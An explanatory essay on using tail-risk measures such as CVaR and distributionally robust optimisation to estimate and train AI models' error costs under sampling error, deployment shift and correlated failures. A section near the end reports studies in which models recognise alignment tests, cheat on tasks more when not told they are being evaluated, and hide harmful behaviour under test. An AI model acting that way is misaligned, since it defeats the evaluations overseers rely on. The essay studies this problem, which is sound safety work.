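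Shrinkage works only as well as its prior. The 2026 version of *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* simulated 10,000 experiments and kept those with statistically significant results. Their raw estimates were too high on average, but estimates shrunk with the correct prior were not. In an earlier version, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warned that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably most of all when results have been selected for significance.

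CVaR does not adjust for the number of tests. Two models with the same proportions of each loss get the same score, even if one was tested a hundred times as often.

### A cost estimate that is rarely too low

A developer may want an estimate that the true expected cost is very unlikely to exceed. The sample average can't provide this, because it is typically too low about half the time however much data there is, although the shortfall shrinks as the data grow. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, looked for the lowest estimate whose chance of being too low falls at least as fast as e^(−rn), to leading order, as the number of samples n grows. The developer chooses the rate r, and the guarantee must hold for every decision and every possible true distribution.

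They proved that there is a single best answer among estimates that depend continuously on the observed frequencies. With P̂ for those frequencies, it is

the largest E_P[L] over all distributions P with D(P̂‖P) ≤ r

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy. This is a DRO estimate, although the researchers had not required one. The proof assumes independent samples and a finite list of possible outcomes. It relies on Sanov's theorem, which implies that the chance of samples from P looking like P̂ is roughly e^(−n × D(P̂‖P)). A distribution closer than r to the data could therefore have produced them more often than the guarantee allows the estimate to fail. Any lower estimate would be too low for one of these distributions, and so would fail too often.

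For small r, the estimate is approximately the sample average plus √(2r) standard deviations of the loss. With 1,000 losses in the same proportions as the earlier list of ten, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 6.7. Setting r at 0.005 makes e^(−rn) about 0.7% and raises the estimate from 5 to about 5.7. CVaR gives the same figure at a tail fraction α of about 88%. At an α of 20%, it gives 16.5 for any number of losses in these proportions. So a developer who uses CVaR to allow for sampling error should usually choose a much larger α than 1% or 5%, and move it towards 1 as data accumulate.

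### Whether the decision improves

Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, asked whether such methods also lead to better decisions. Lam measured a decision by its optimality gap, the difference between its true expected cost and that of the best possible decision. Lam's theorem compares ERM with methods that add an amount λ of caution, which shrinks to zero as data accumulate. These methods include penalties on large parameters, DRO with relative entropy and similar divergences, and penalised Bayesian methods.

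The argument is easiest to follow with one parameter. Near the best value, expected cost curves upwards, so the gap is about h/2 times the squared error in the parameter, where h measures the curvature. ERM's error is about Y/√n, where Y is a normally distributed variable with mean zero. Caution shifts the parameter by a further λK, where K is a fixed number, so the gap becomes

(h/2) × (Y²/n + λ²K² + 2λKY/√n)

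The first term is ERM's gap. The second is never negative, so it can only widen the gap. The third is as likely to widen the gap as to narrow it, because Y is as likely to be positive as negative. The cautious method's gap is therefore larger on average and more variable. For example, if h is 2, n is 100, λK is 0.1 and Y is either 1 or −1, ERM's gap is 0.01 in both cases, while the cautious method's gap is either 0.04 or 0, which averages 0.02.

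Lam concludes that, with large samples, ERM is at least as good in second-order stochastic dominance, meaning that for every increasing convex function f, the average of f(gap) is no higher under ERM, apart from a negligible error. One such function is the square, which penalises large gaps more than proportionately. So even a developer averse to the risk of an unlucky training set has no reason to add caution. Regularisation can still reduce the average gap slightly, as in ridge regression, but the improvement is of order 1/n² when the gap is of order 1/n.

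If λ shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, the cautious method's gap becomes many times larger than ERM's. With CVaR at a fixed α below 1, the degree of caution doesn't shrink as data grow. Unless the same model happens to minimise both CVaR and expected cost, training on CVaR won't find the model with the lowest expected cost, however much data the developer collects.

### Why the two theorems agree

Van Parys and colleagues' paper, subtitled "Distributionally Robust Optimization is Optimal", proves a theorem about how often the predicted cost is too low. Lam's theorem is about the true cost of the decision, so the two results are compatible despite the subtitle. Suppose a developer adds 0.5 to the estimated cost of every model. The estimates will be too low much less often, but the developer will still choose the same model, so the true cost won't change.

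Lam discusses this difference and accepts that a reliable upper estimate is useful when the stakes are high. A developer can choose the model with ERM and still report the robust estimate of its cost. The guarantee still applies because the proof by Van Parys and colleagues covers all possible decisions at once, including one the developer chose using the same data. The developer could then use that estimate to decide whether to deploy the model.

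### Where Lam's conditions fail

Lam's theorem assumes a smooth problem with a fixed number of parameters and a much larger number of samples. Lam lists several situations in which other methods can do better than ERM:

- With small samples, some methods for problems such as inventory control consistently beat it.
- With many parameters of which few matter, penalties that push most of them to zero help, and so do some forms of DRO that are equivalent to such penalties.
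- With losses that are not smooth, ERM's gap may shrink only like 1/√n, and DRO can speed this up to 1/n in some examples.
- With many related problems to solve at once, shrinking each solution towards a pooled one can help.

The theorem does not cover large neural networks, because they may have more parameters than training examples and many different parameter settings that fit the data. A tail objective could therefore still improve their decisions, but this does not show that one will. None of Lam's examples is about CVaR with a small tail fraction, and robust training increased the error rate on all eight datasets in the experiments by Hu and colleagues.

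The normal approximation also fails for rare events, even in a large sample, because its accuracy depends on how many of the events the sample contains. In 100,000 tests of Model A, the expected number of catastrophes is 1, and the distribution of the number observed is far from normal. The table assumes that the developer has measured the rate of minor errors exactly.

| Catastrophes in the sample | Probability | Estimated expected cost | Estimated CVaR at 1% |
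|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.12 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.22 | 21.0 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.32 or more | 31.0 or more |

The true values are 0.12 and 11.0, so CVaR is at least as unreliable as the average here. If the developer tests A and B on separate sets of 100,000 cases, average cost favours A, whose true expected cost is lower, about 75% of the time. CVaR at 1% favours B about 60% of the time and A about 4%, and otherwise the models tie. In a third of these comparisons neither model causes a catastrophe, which accounts for most of the ties. Both models then have a CVaR of exactly 1, even though B made about 18,000 more minor errors.

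### Average cost against sensitivity

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Is a Multi-Objective Problem*, give a different reason to use DRO. They define a decision's worst-case sensitivity as how fast its worst-case expected cost rises as the set of permitted distributions starts to grow from the original one. For small sets, the DRO objective is approximately the expected cost plus a multiple of this sensitivity. Changing the size of the set therefore changes the balance between low average cost and low sensitivity to a wrong model.

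The type of set determines the measure of sensitivity. For relative entropy and other smooth divergences, the measure is the standard deviation of the cost, which is about 32 for Model A and 10 for Model B. A's mean cost is 0.09 lower, but A is three times as sensitive to error. If the objective is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, B is better at any multiple above about 0.004. Gotoh and colleagues also show that CVaR is itself sensitive to error, by an amount equal to CVaR minus VaR, because a sample CVaR averages relatively few points. At 1%, this difference is about 10 for A and 1 for B.

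Gotoh, Kim and Lim's earlier experiments, in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (2017), suggest that a little robustness can reduce variance substantially with little loss in average performance. They estimated performance by repeatedly resampling the data. On a breast cancer dataset with 569 patients, a robust classifier improved the average log-likelihood by 1.1% and cut its variance by about 33%. In a portfolio problem with ten assets and only 50 months of data, no amount of robustness improved the average result, but one setting cut the variance by 42% while reducing average utility by 0.07%. They proved that this pattern holds generally for small amounts of robustness, and that any improvement in the mean is small and not guaranteed.

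Whether lower variance is worth having depends on why the developer wants it. Lam responds to this line of work with the double-counting argument that the loss function should already include any concern about risk. Lam adds that variation between cases largely averages out when a model handles many of them. Over a million independent cases, the standard deviation of A's average cost is 0.03. Lower sensitivity is still valuable to a developer who suspects that the probabilities are wrong, but then the set should reflect the suspected error. Gotoh and colleagues warn that protecting against errors in one tail can make a decision more vulnerable to errors in the other. They see no reason why a conventional confidence level such as 95% should give good results.

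### A catastrophe missing from the data

In the 37% of tests where Model A causes no catastrophe, ERM and CVaR both treat the risk of catastrophe as zero. Lowering α doesn't help, because CVaR's dual form can only multiply the sample probabilities, and any multiple of zero is zero. Even the largest loss in the sample is only 1. Van Parys and colleagues likewise criticise the more common form of relative-entropy DRO for considering only distributions over outcomes that have already occurred, since a limited sample can miss possible outcomes.

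A statistical bound does account for a catastrophe that has not appeared in testing. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the rate. After 100,000 clean tests the bound is 3 in 100,000, so catastrophes costing 10,000 each could add up to 0.30 to A's expected cost, bringing it to 0.32 with minor errors included. The DRO estimate of Van Parys and colleagues is practically the same when r is 3/n, provided the developer has listed catastrophe as a possible outcome. Their formal guarantee for finite samples is much looser. With three possible outcomes, r must be about 37.5/n to guarantee at most a 5% chance of underestimating the cost, which raises the estimate to almost 3.8.

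Suppose having people do the job costs 0.25 per case. ERM's estimate of 0.02 strongly favours deploying A, but with a bound of 0.32, the tests have not ruled out that A is worse than using people. About 30,000 more clean tests would bring the bound below 0.25. The bound is less useful for choosing between A and B if neither has caused a catastrophe, because it adds 0.30 to both estimates.

Acting on the bound would be a worst-case rule, like maxmin expected utility. A developer who minimises expected cost would use a prior. If the prior treats every catastrophe rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the mean rate after k catastrophes in n tests is (k + 1)/(n + 2), or about 1 in 100,000 after a clean run. A's expected cost is then 0.12, and the developer would deploy it. Another standard prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, halves the estimated rate and gives an expected cost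 of 0.07. The choice of prior matters a great deal when the data contain no catastrophes, so the developer should base it on evidence such as the record of similar systems.

When losses are heavy-tailed, another option is to extrapolate from large losses to larger ones. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) did this in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, and their financial hedging policies lost less in extreme scenarios than policies trained on ordinary sample CVaR.

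### Searching for the catastrophe

A developer can also look for catastrophes where they are most likely. Ordinary sampling is inefficient when catastrophes are rare. By the formula in *Safe Start* (Lam and Meesena, 2026), estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10%, with 95% confidence, takes about 200 million samples. Importance sampling reduces that number by drawing dangerous cases more often and giving each one less weight in the estimate.

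Suppose A's catastrophes happen only in one kind of situation, which makes up 1 in 1,000 cases, and A fails in 1% of those. A developer who runs 100,000 tests in that situation will see about 1,000 catastrophes. Multiplying the 1% failure rate by 1 in 1,000 gives an overall rate of 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 3% of that rate. The same number of ordinary tests would have produced one catastrophe on average. This calculation requires the developer to know how common the dangerous situation is and to be right that catastrophes don't occur elsewhere. Finding a failure without learning how often it occurs shows that the risk is not zero, but isn't enough to calculate an expected cost.

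Training on such a search is harder than measuring a finished model, because the most informative tests depend on how the model fails, and that changes during training. Lam and Meesena show that even repeatedly updating the search may not be enough. They illustrate this by using Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR to find an extreme threshold of a normal distribution. When the starting threshold was too low, small steps made very slow progress and larger ones overshot. When it was high enough that exceeding it was already very unlikely, training was stable with importance sampling, but needed 10,000 times as many samples per step to be equally stable without it.

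They therefore recommend a "safe start", beginning training with a model whose catastrophe risk is already low. In the running example, training would start from B and reduce its minor errors, rather than start from A and try to remove its catastrophes.

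## Which deployment shifts does a tail objective cover?

The situations a model meets in use often differ from those in its training data. The dual form of CVaR gives a guarantee for some of these shifts. If no situation is more than 1/α times as common in use as in training, and the model still behaves the same way in each situation, its expected cost in use is at most its CVaR in training.

At α = 1%, for example, Model A will cost at most 11.0 per case on average and Model B at most 2.0, provided that no kind of case becomes more than 100 times as common. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) expresses the same condition in terms of subpopulations. A distribution stays within the cap exactly when it is the distribution of some subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the original population. If a hospital's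 patients are 2% of the people in a medical dataset, CVaR at any level up to 2% is an upper bound on the model's expected cost at that hospital.

The guarantee limits how high the cost can be, but the model with the lower limit won't necessarily do better. Suppose minor errors become twice as common in use and catastrophes do not. A then costs 0.14 per case and B costs 0.41. Both figures are within the limits, but a developer who chose B for its lower CVaR has the more costly model. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that their method may do no better than ERM when the actual shift is not the worst one.

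### Setting α from a forecast

Suppose legal questions make up 1% of an assistant's training data, and the developer expects them to make up 30% of its use after several law firms adopt it. Legal questions become 30 times as common, and everything else becomes about 0.7 times as common, falling from 99% to 70%. The largest density ratio is 30, so the guarantee applies only if α is at most 1/30, or about 3.3%.

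On the hedge reading, α is therefore a claim about the world that could be wrong, and records of how use changed after earlier releases are evidence for or against a value. On the risk-attitude reading, α expresses how much the developer minds bad outcomes, so no such record could show that it was too high or too low. The difference matters for A and B, whose CVaRs are equal at an α of about 11%. A developer who is confident that nothing will become more than five times as common can use an α of 20%, at which CVaR ranks A first. One who has to allow for a factor of 30 needs an α of about 3%, at which CVaR ranks B first.

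Shifts in several features at once can require a much smaller α. Suppose questions in Portuguese also grow from 5% to 25% of use, and language and subject are independent before and after the shift. Legal questions in Portuguese then grow from 0.05% to 7.5% of use, a factor of 150, so α must be about 0.7% or lower. If ten independent features each doubled in frequency, the combination of all ten would become 1,024 times as common.

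An allowance for deployment shift shouldn't shrink as data accumulate, unlike an allowance for sampling error. If 1% of the training examples are legal questions, a million examples match the law firms' needs no better than a thousand do. Duchi and Namkoong make the same distinction, and they hold the size of their uncertainty sets fixed when protecting against a shift.

They regard the right choice of set as an open problem and offer two rules of thumb. The first sorts the data by the value the model has to predict, divides it into five equal groups, holds back a fifth of each group and chooses the setting that does best on the worst held-back part. The second uses a small extra dataset from a subpopulation on which models do worse than average. Both are reasonable only if future shifts resemble the variation within the available data.

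### What each set protects against

Duchi and Namkoong study a family of sets that includes CVaR's as a limiting case. Each set has a size ρ and an exponent k above 1, which determines how steeply large density ratios count against the opponent. They show that the highest expected cost over the set is

min over t of { c × (E[(L − t)₊^m])^(1/m) + t }

where m = k/(k − 1) and c = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k). As k grows without limit, m approaches 1 and the expression takes the form of Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR. At k = 2, m is also 2, so the formula squares the losses above the threshold before averaging them, and the largest ones count for more.

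The two kinds of set cover different shifts. CVaR limits the largest density ratio, whereas the set with k = 2 limits the average of (ratio − 1)²/2 to ρ. To cover the growth in legal questions, ρ must be about 4.2. At that size, the set still excludes some shifts that CVaR at 3.3% covers. For example, if a group that makes up 3.3% of the training data becomes all of the use, ρ would have to be 14.5. The set also covers some shifts that CVaR excludes. If a normally distributed sensor reading drifts upwards by one standard deviation, a ρ of 0.86 covers the drift, but strictly no value of α does, because the density ratio has no upper limit. In practice, only about 0.2% of the new readings fall where the ratio exceeds 30, the limit for CVaR at 3.3%, but they matter if catastrophes are concentrated there.

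Duchi and Namkoong also calculated how training against these sets changes the resulting model. In one example, a single estimate is used for several populations with different averages. The ordinary estimate is the overall average. As α falls towards zero, the CVaR estimate moves to the point that minimizes the largest distance to any population's average, even though the method doesn't use information about which population each case came from. If 90% of cases come from a population with an average of 0 and 10% from one with an average of 10, the ordinary estimate is 1 and the limiting CVaR estimate is 5. With squared error as the loss, 5 is better than 1 only if the second population grows to more than 30% of cases.

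In another example, the true relationship and the model are both linear, and the noise is symmetric with a single peak. The true parameters then give the best distribution of losses whatever the inputs are, so ERM and robust training have the same ideal solution. A tail objective can help with a shift only when one model cannot fit all the situations equally well, or when there are too few data to find the model that can.

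Duchi and Namkoong tested this type of training on simulated data in which labels followed a simple rule 90% of the time. They trained linear classifiers on 100 examples, then gradually rotated the rule in the test data until it pointed the opposite way. ERM had the lowest average loss under the original rule, and the most robust classifier had the lowest after large rotations. They trained the robust classifiers with ρ = 0.5, but covering a complete reversal at k = 2 requires a ρ of about 3.6, so the robust classifiers' advantage extended to shifts beyond their formal guarantee.

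Wider protection can require more data. For k of 2 or more, the gap between the trained model's worst-case cost and the lowest achievable one shrinks roughly like 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so halving the gap takes four times as many examples. At k = 1.5, the rate is roughly 1/n^(1/3), and halving the gap takes eight times as many. Duchi and Namkoong proved that no method can improve on these rates in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

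### Situations absent from training

A tail objective only reweights the training data, so it cannot cover a situation missing from that data. If a kind of request grows from 0% to 5% of use, its density ratio is infinite and no α covers the shift. Larger samples from the same source don't help, because they also lack those requests.

AI developers face this gap in practice. OpenAI notes that people now use AI very differently from a few years ago, so older public conversations may not show which failures occur in current use, or how often.

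The developer can still calculate a limit by treating new situations separately. If they make up a share ε of use, no error costs more than M, and the familiar situations satisfy the cap, then

expected cost in use ≤ (1 − ε) × CVaR_α + ε × M

For Model A at α = 1%, with a maximum cost of 10,000, the limit rises by about 10 if new situations make up 1 in 1,000 cases, which almost doubles it to 21. Reducing that figure requires evidence about the new situations, such as test results, or a safeguard that limits what the model can do in them.

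### Shifts that would never happen

CVaR's set is also too wide, because it allows the opponent to reweight individual examples. Suppose every error by the assistant costs 10, and it makes errors on 40% of legal questions and 2% of others. Its expected cost is 0.24 in training and 1.34 once legal questions make up 30% of use. But its CVaR at 3.3% is 7.1, over five times the expected cost after that shift. This is because the opponent makes the questions the assistant got wrong 30 times as common, whatever their subject, rather than making legal questions as a whole more common.

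Some of those errors may only reflect mistakes in the data. If annotators mislabelled 1% of the examples, a well-trained model could have high losses on nearly all of them, and they could fill much of the tail. No law firm would bring the assistant a set of questions made up largely of annotation errors. Hu and colleagues trace the weakness of robust training for classifiers to the opponent's freedom to choose each example's weight independently. To fix this, they limit the opponent to shifts that could plausibly happen.

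All three sets in the table are just large enough to include the expected growth in legal questions to the assistant.

| What the opponent may do | Highest expected cost |
|---|---|
| Make any case up to 30 times as common (CVaR) | 7.1 |
| Reweight any case, within the k = 2 limit | 4.7 |
| Raise only the share of legal questions, to at most 30% | 1.3 |

### Known groups

The last row corresponds to Hu and colleagues' method. The developer sorts the training data into categories, and the opponent may change how common each category is but not the distribution of data within it. The categories can be classes, subtypes of a class, or the times and places of data collection. For one type of divergence and a small set, the worst-case cost is the average cost plus √δ times the standard deviation of cost between categories, where δ is the size of the set. A model does well if its average cost is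 low and varies little between categories.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets, using the classes as categories. Its worst-case error rate was lower than ERM's on seven and not really different on the eighth. On one dataset of letters, the worst-case error rate fell from 36.6% to 22.5%, while the ordinary error rate rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. When the categories were subtypes instead, the worst-case rate on the letters fell from 52.1% to 43.0%, but the ordinary rate nearly doubled, from 17.5% to 34.2%. Robust training without categories had a higher worst-case rate on that task than ERM, at 60.1%.

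These tests reweighted the categories as the training had prepared for, so they show that the method works when its assumption is true. The assumption fails if the content of a category changes. For example, the law firms' questions may be harder than the legal questions in the training data, and then the assistant's error rate on them will not be 40%. The worst-group training that improved accuracy on rare groups of photographs depends on the same assumption.

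### Shifts in the inputs

A developer who can't name the groups may still be willing to assume that only the inputs will change. In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) let the opponent choose any large enough subpopulation of inputs, but not of labels. They show that the worst case is the CVaR of each input's average loss over the labels it might have. Because of this averaging, an input that annotators mislabel 1% of the time has a slightly higher average loss, but the opponent can't single out the mislabelled examples.

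The method provides no such benefit if each input has only one possible label, because the two CVaRs are then the same. It also requires an estimate of the average loss for each input, which is difficult when every input appears only once. Duchi and colleagues therefore assume that similar inputs have similar average losses, but their theoretical guarantee then improves very slowly with more data when inputs have many dimensions. With ten dimensions and a typical setting, halving the error bound would take about 2,000 times as much data, although the method did much better than this in their experiments.

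Duchi and colleagues also warn that the relationship between inputs and labels may change. It usually stays fixed when annotators label an image by looking at it. But when predicting whether someone will reoffend, unrecorded factors such as income may differ between groups and affect the outcome, so people with the same recorded details have different risks. The researchers extend their method to this case, but its limit on cost then depends on how strong the unrecorded factors are.

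The developer can narrow the set further by naming the variables that may shift. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) evaluates a model on the worst subpopulation that can be selected using only chosen variables, while the distribution of certain others stays fixed. Even then, the worst case may be implausible. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives an example in which only the relationship between illness and medical test orders may shift. For a model that predicts illness from test orders, the worst case is that doctors become less likely to order tests for sick patients and more likely to order them for healthy ones, which is rarely how test-ordering policies change.

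### Moving cases instead of reweighting them

Wasserstein sets allow for inputs that never appeared in training, which reweighting can't introduce. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. Moving 1% of cases by a distance of 10 uses as much of the opponent's allowance as moving every case by 0.1. The opponent can therefore create new inputs, provided that they are close enough to training inputs. Kuhn and colleagues relate DRO to adversarial training, in which developers train a model on slightly altered examples designed to mislead it.

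Wasserstein sets require a distance measure that reflects how similar two cases are. Such a measure may be reasonable for sensor readings, but it is harder to justify for text, where adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction. The cost must also change gradually. If moving an input by one unit never changes its cost by more than K, then an average movement of d can't raise the expected cost by more than K × d. A system that goes from a minor error to a catastrophe when an input changes slightly has a very large K, so the limit is of little use. Duchi and Namkoong add that Wasserstein problems are difficult to compute and that practical formulas exist only in restricted cases.

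### When the developer can predict the shift

A developer who knows how often each situation will come up in use doesn't need to train for a worst case. Importance weighting multiplies each training example's loss by the density ratio for its situation and then minimises the average. For the assistant, legal questions get a weight of 30 and everything else about 0.7. The weighted average cost is 1.34, which will match the average cost in use if the forecast is correct. Duchi and colleagues point out that such methods generally need samples from the new setting, though these often don't need labels.

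An uncertain forecast doesn't necessarily change this, because only the mean matters. If the share of legal questions is equally likely to be 5% or 55%, the developer can still use the mean, 30%. The case for CVaR is stronger when the developer can say roughly how much the frequency of situations might change, but not which situations will become more or less common. Duchi and Namkoong describe worst-case training as importance weighting without a known target distribution.

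Large weights make the estimate less precise. About 100 of 10,000 training examples are legal questions, and these account for 30% of the weighted total. If losses vary about equally in both groups, the weighted average is only about as precise as an ordinary average of 1,050 examples. Collecting more legal questions would make the estimate more precise and show whether those from law firms are different.

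### When someone causes the shift

An attacker can change input frequencies far more than ordinary changes in use do. Suppose a phrase that triggers a catastrophe appears in one in a billion training inputs. An attacker who discovers the phrase can put it in every input, which makes it a billion times as common. To cover this shift, α has to be one in a billion.

At that level, CVaR is practically the maximum loss. In a sample of a million cases, the tail would contain one thousandth of a case, so the sample's CVaR is its largest loss. CVaR also can't distinguish between models A and B, because once α is at or below 1 in a million, catastrophes fill the entire tail for both, and both have a CVaR of 10,000.

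The phrase's frequency in training is also a poor guide to the risk of attack, which depends on how easily someone can find the phrase. If attackers send 1 in 10,000 inputs and always know a working trigger, they add 1 to the expected cost of either model. If they instead find A's trigger 90% of the time and B's 10% of the time, and ordinary use is unchanged, A's expected cost is 1.02 and B's is 0.31. A developer can estimate those chances by hiring people to attack both models, but not by reweighting ordinary data.

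### Models that suspect a test

The guarantee assumes that a model behaves in each situation as it did when developers measured its costs. That assumption can fail if the model recognises tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

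Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes awareness of a test from invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not the model suspects one. Anthropic reported that 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 showed signs that an internal belief about being tested had influenced a substantive choice. cheema objects that Anthropic said little about the size or direction of the effect.

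Other evidence shows that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could cheat on. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. peralice describes these findings as very tentative. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour.

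Models can also do worse in evaluation than in deployment. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation measured changed their success rates substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

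Reweighting test results doesn't solve this problem, because it changes how much each result counts but not the result itself. Suppose a model cheats in 7% of tests and 34% of real tasks, and each instance costs 1. CVaR at 20% on the test results is 0.35, which happens to just cover the real average cost of 0.34. But if the model never cheats in tests, CVaR is zero at every α, however often it cheats in real tasks.

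If the model did not mention suspecting a test in 4% of tests, an α of 4% would let the opponent give those tests all the weight. They may still not represent real use, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, real use may contain cues that no test does, and the 4% may be unusually simple tasks.

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* instead presents a method for making the tests more like real use. The method takes conversations from a recent deployment, removes identifying details, keeps the opening of each one and has the new model continue from there. This also makes the mix of situations more representative. Developers can confirm only after release that the new model behaves the same way in real use.

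## What if errors are correlated or cannot be undone?

Even tests that predict exactly how often a model will fail in use may not show whether its failures will come one at a time or all together. The worst 1% has so far usually meant the worst 1% of single cases, but a developer may care more about the worst 1% of long tasks, or about how badly a whole deployment could go. CVaR can be low for single cases but very high for the deployment.

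### The same errors at three scales

Suppose a system makes a million decisions, fails in 1 in 10,000 of them, and each failure costs 1. If the failures are independent, the total cost will be close to 100. But they may have a common cause, such as a flaw that a software update triggers in every copy of the model. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the flaw is triggered and all million decisions fail, and otherwise none do, the expected number of failures is still 100.

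| | Independent failures | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per decision | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| CVaR at 1% of single decisions | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expected total | 100 | 100 |
| CVaR at 1% of the total | about 127 | 10,000 |
| Chance of no failures at all | practically zero | 99.99% |

If failures are independent, the total number of failures has a standard deviation of 10, and by the normal approximation the worst 1% of deployments average about 27 failures more than the mean (2.67 standard deviations). If failures have a common cause, one in a hundred of the worst 1% of deployments has a million failures and the rest have none, for an average of 10,000.

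Average loss and example-level CVaR depend only on how often each loss occurs, so each is the same for both systems, whatever the tail fraction α. Testing may make the more dangerous system look safer. In a single batch of a million tests, the first system would fail about 100 times and the second would almost certainly not fail. The rule that n clean tests put the failure rate below about 3/n assumes independent tests, but the second system's million tests amount to one.

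An episode is a complete task made up of many steps, so it falls between a single decision and a whole deployment. Suppose two agents each fail at 1% of steps, and every task has 100 steps. If the first agent's failures are independent, its worst 1% of tasks contain 4.4 failures on average. If the second agent misunderstands 1% of its tasks and fails at every step of those, its worst 1% of tasks contain 100 failures each.

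Real agents show some of this clustering. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use computers, scores each task with several checks. For all 15 models, failed checks clustered more than independent errors would. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that differences in task difficulty alone can make errors look correlated. But when *CLASHarness* grouped tasks by difficulty, the clustering remained for the top models on easy and medium tasks, which suggests that these models misunderstand whole tasks instead of making isolated slips.

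A developer can train on the tail of the distribution of total episode costs, but the learning signal may then arrive only at the end of each episode. Muni and colleagues spread the signal over the steps by giving the system a budget for the episode's total cost. Without discounting, a step carries no penalty until the running total exceeds the budget, and each unit of cost beyond the budget adds one unit of penalty. With a budget of 5 and steps that cost 3, 4 and 2, the penalties are 0, 2 and 2. They add up to 4, the amount by which the total cost exceeds the budget, which is the excess over the threshold in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula.

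This works because a system can go through thousands of episodes in training. But a developer rarely has a sample of whole deployments, so estimating the CVaR of a deployment's total requires modeling what could make many decisions fail together.

### What a price per error leaves out

Suppose people can repair up to 100,000 failures, but more would overwhelm them and cause a further 10 million in damage. The independent system still has an expected cost of 100, but the system with a common cause has an expected cost of 0.0001 × (1,000,000 + 10,000,000), or 1,100. No fixed cost per failure can capture this difference, because both systems have 100 expected failures, so any cost c per failure gives both an expected cost of 100c. Example-level CVaR doesn't distinguish them either, because it gives both systems 0.01c per decision.

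Correlation can also be an advantage. Suppose each failure leaks the same secret, so that only the first does any damage. The system with independent failures will almost certainly leak it, while the system whose failures share a common cause has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. A developer who minimised the CVaR of the number of failures would wrongly choose the system with independent failures.

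In both examples, the developer has to assign a cost to the total outcome, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. Expected cost then ranks the two systems correctly without extra weight on the tail. If harm is proportional to the number of failures, the two systems are equally bad on average, and preferring the one with independent failures requires a separate aversion to risk.

Uncertainty about the failure rate has a similar effect to a common cause, because all million decisions share the same unknown rate. Suppose the rate is 0.5 in 10,000 with 90% probability and 5.5 in 10,000 with 10% probability. The mean is still 1 in 10,000, but the total number of failures will be near either 50 or 550, and its CVaR at 1% rises from 127 to about 590. If serious harm begins at 500 failures, its probability is almost 10%, but would be negligible if the rate were known to be 1 in 10,000.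 The earlier result that only the mean rate matters therefore requires harm to be proportional to the number of failures.

### How often do models fail together?

Even a very weak correlation can matter when a system makes many decisions. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a standard formula for the variance of an average over N agents:

variance = σ² × [(1 − r)/N + r]

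Here σ² is the variance of one agent's behaviour and r is the average correlation between pairs. Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. In the example of a million decisions, a correlation of 0.0001 between failures raises the standard deviation of the total from 10 to about 100. A developer would need a lot of data to detect such a correlation.

Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured how similarly the models acted, after accounting for their response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining behaviour was more strongly correlated between more capable models, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. Averaging over any number of models could remove only about half of a single model's variance.

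They then simulated markets in which copies of one model traded alongside traders who acted at random. More copies kept the price closer to the true value, because the copies agreed and were right. Next, they gave every copy the same false commentary, which claimed the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were copies, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline. Whether agreement helped or harmed therefore depended on whether the shared information was correct.

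Correlation also weakens systems in which several models check the same case. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study of three agents that sorted cases by urgency, in which the agents erred together 3.53 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Using different models helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models and built groups of five whose answers differed in structure. By majority vote, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than groups of similar ability. They warn that the number of agents or providers is a poor guide to whether the agents will fail together.

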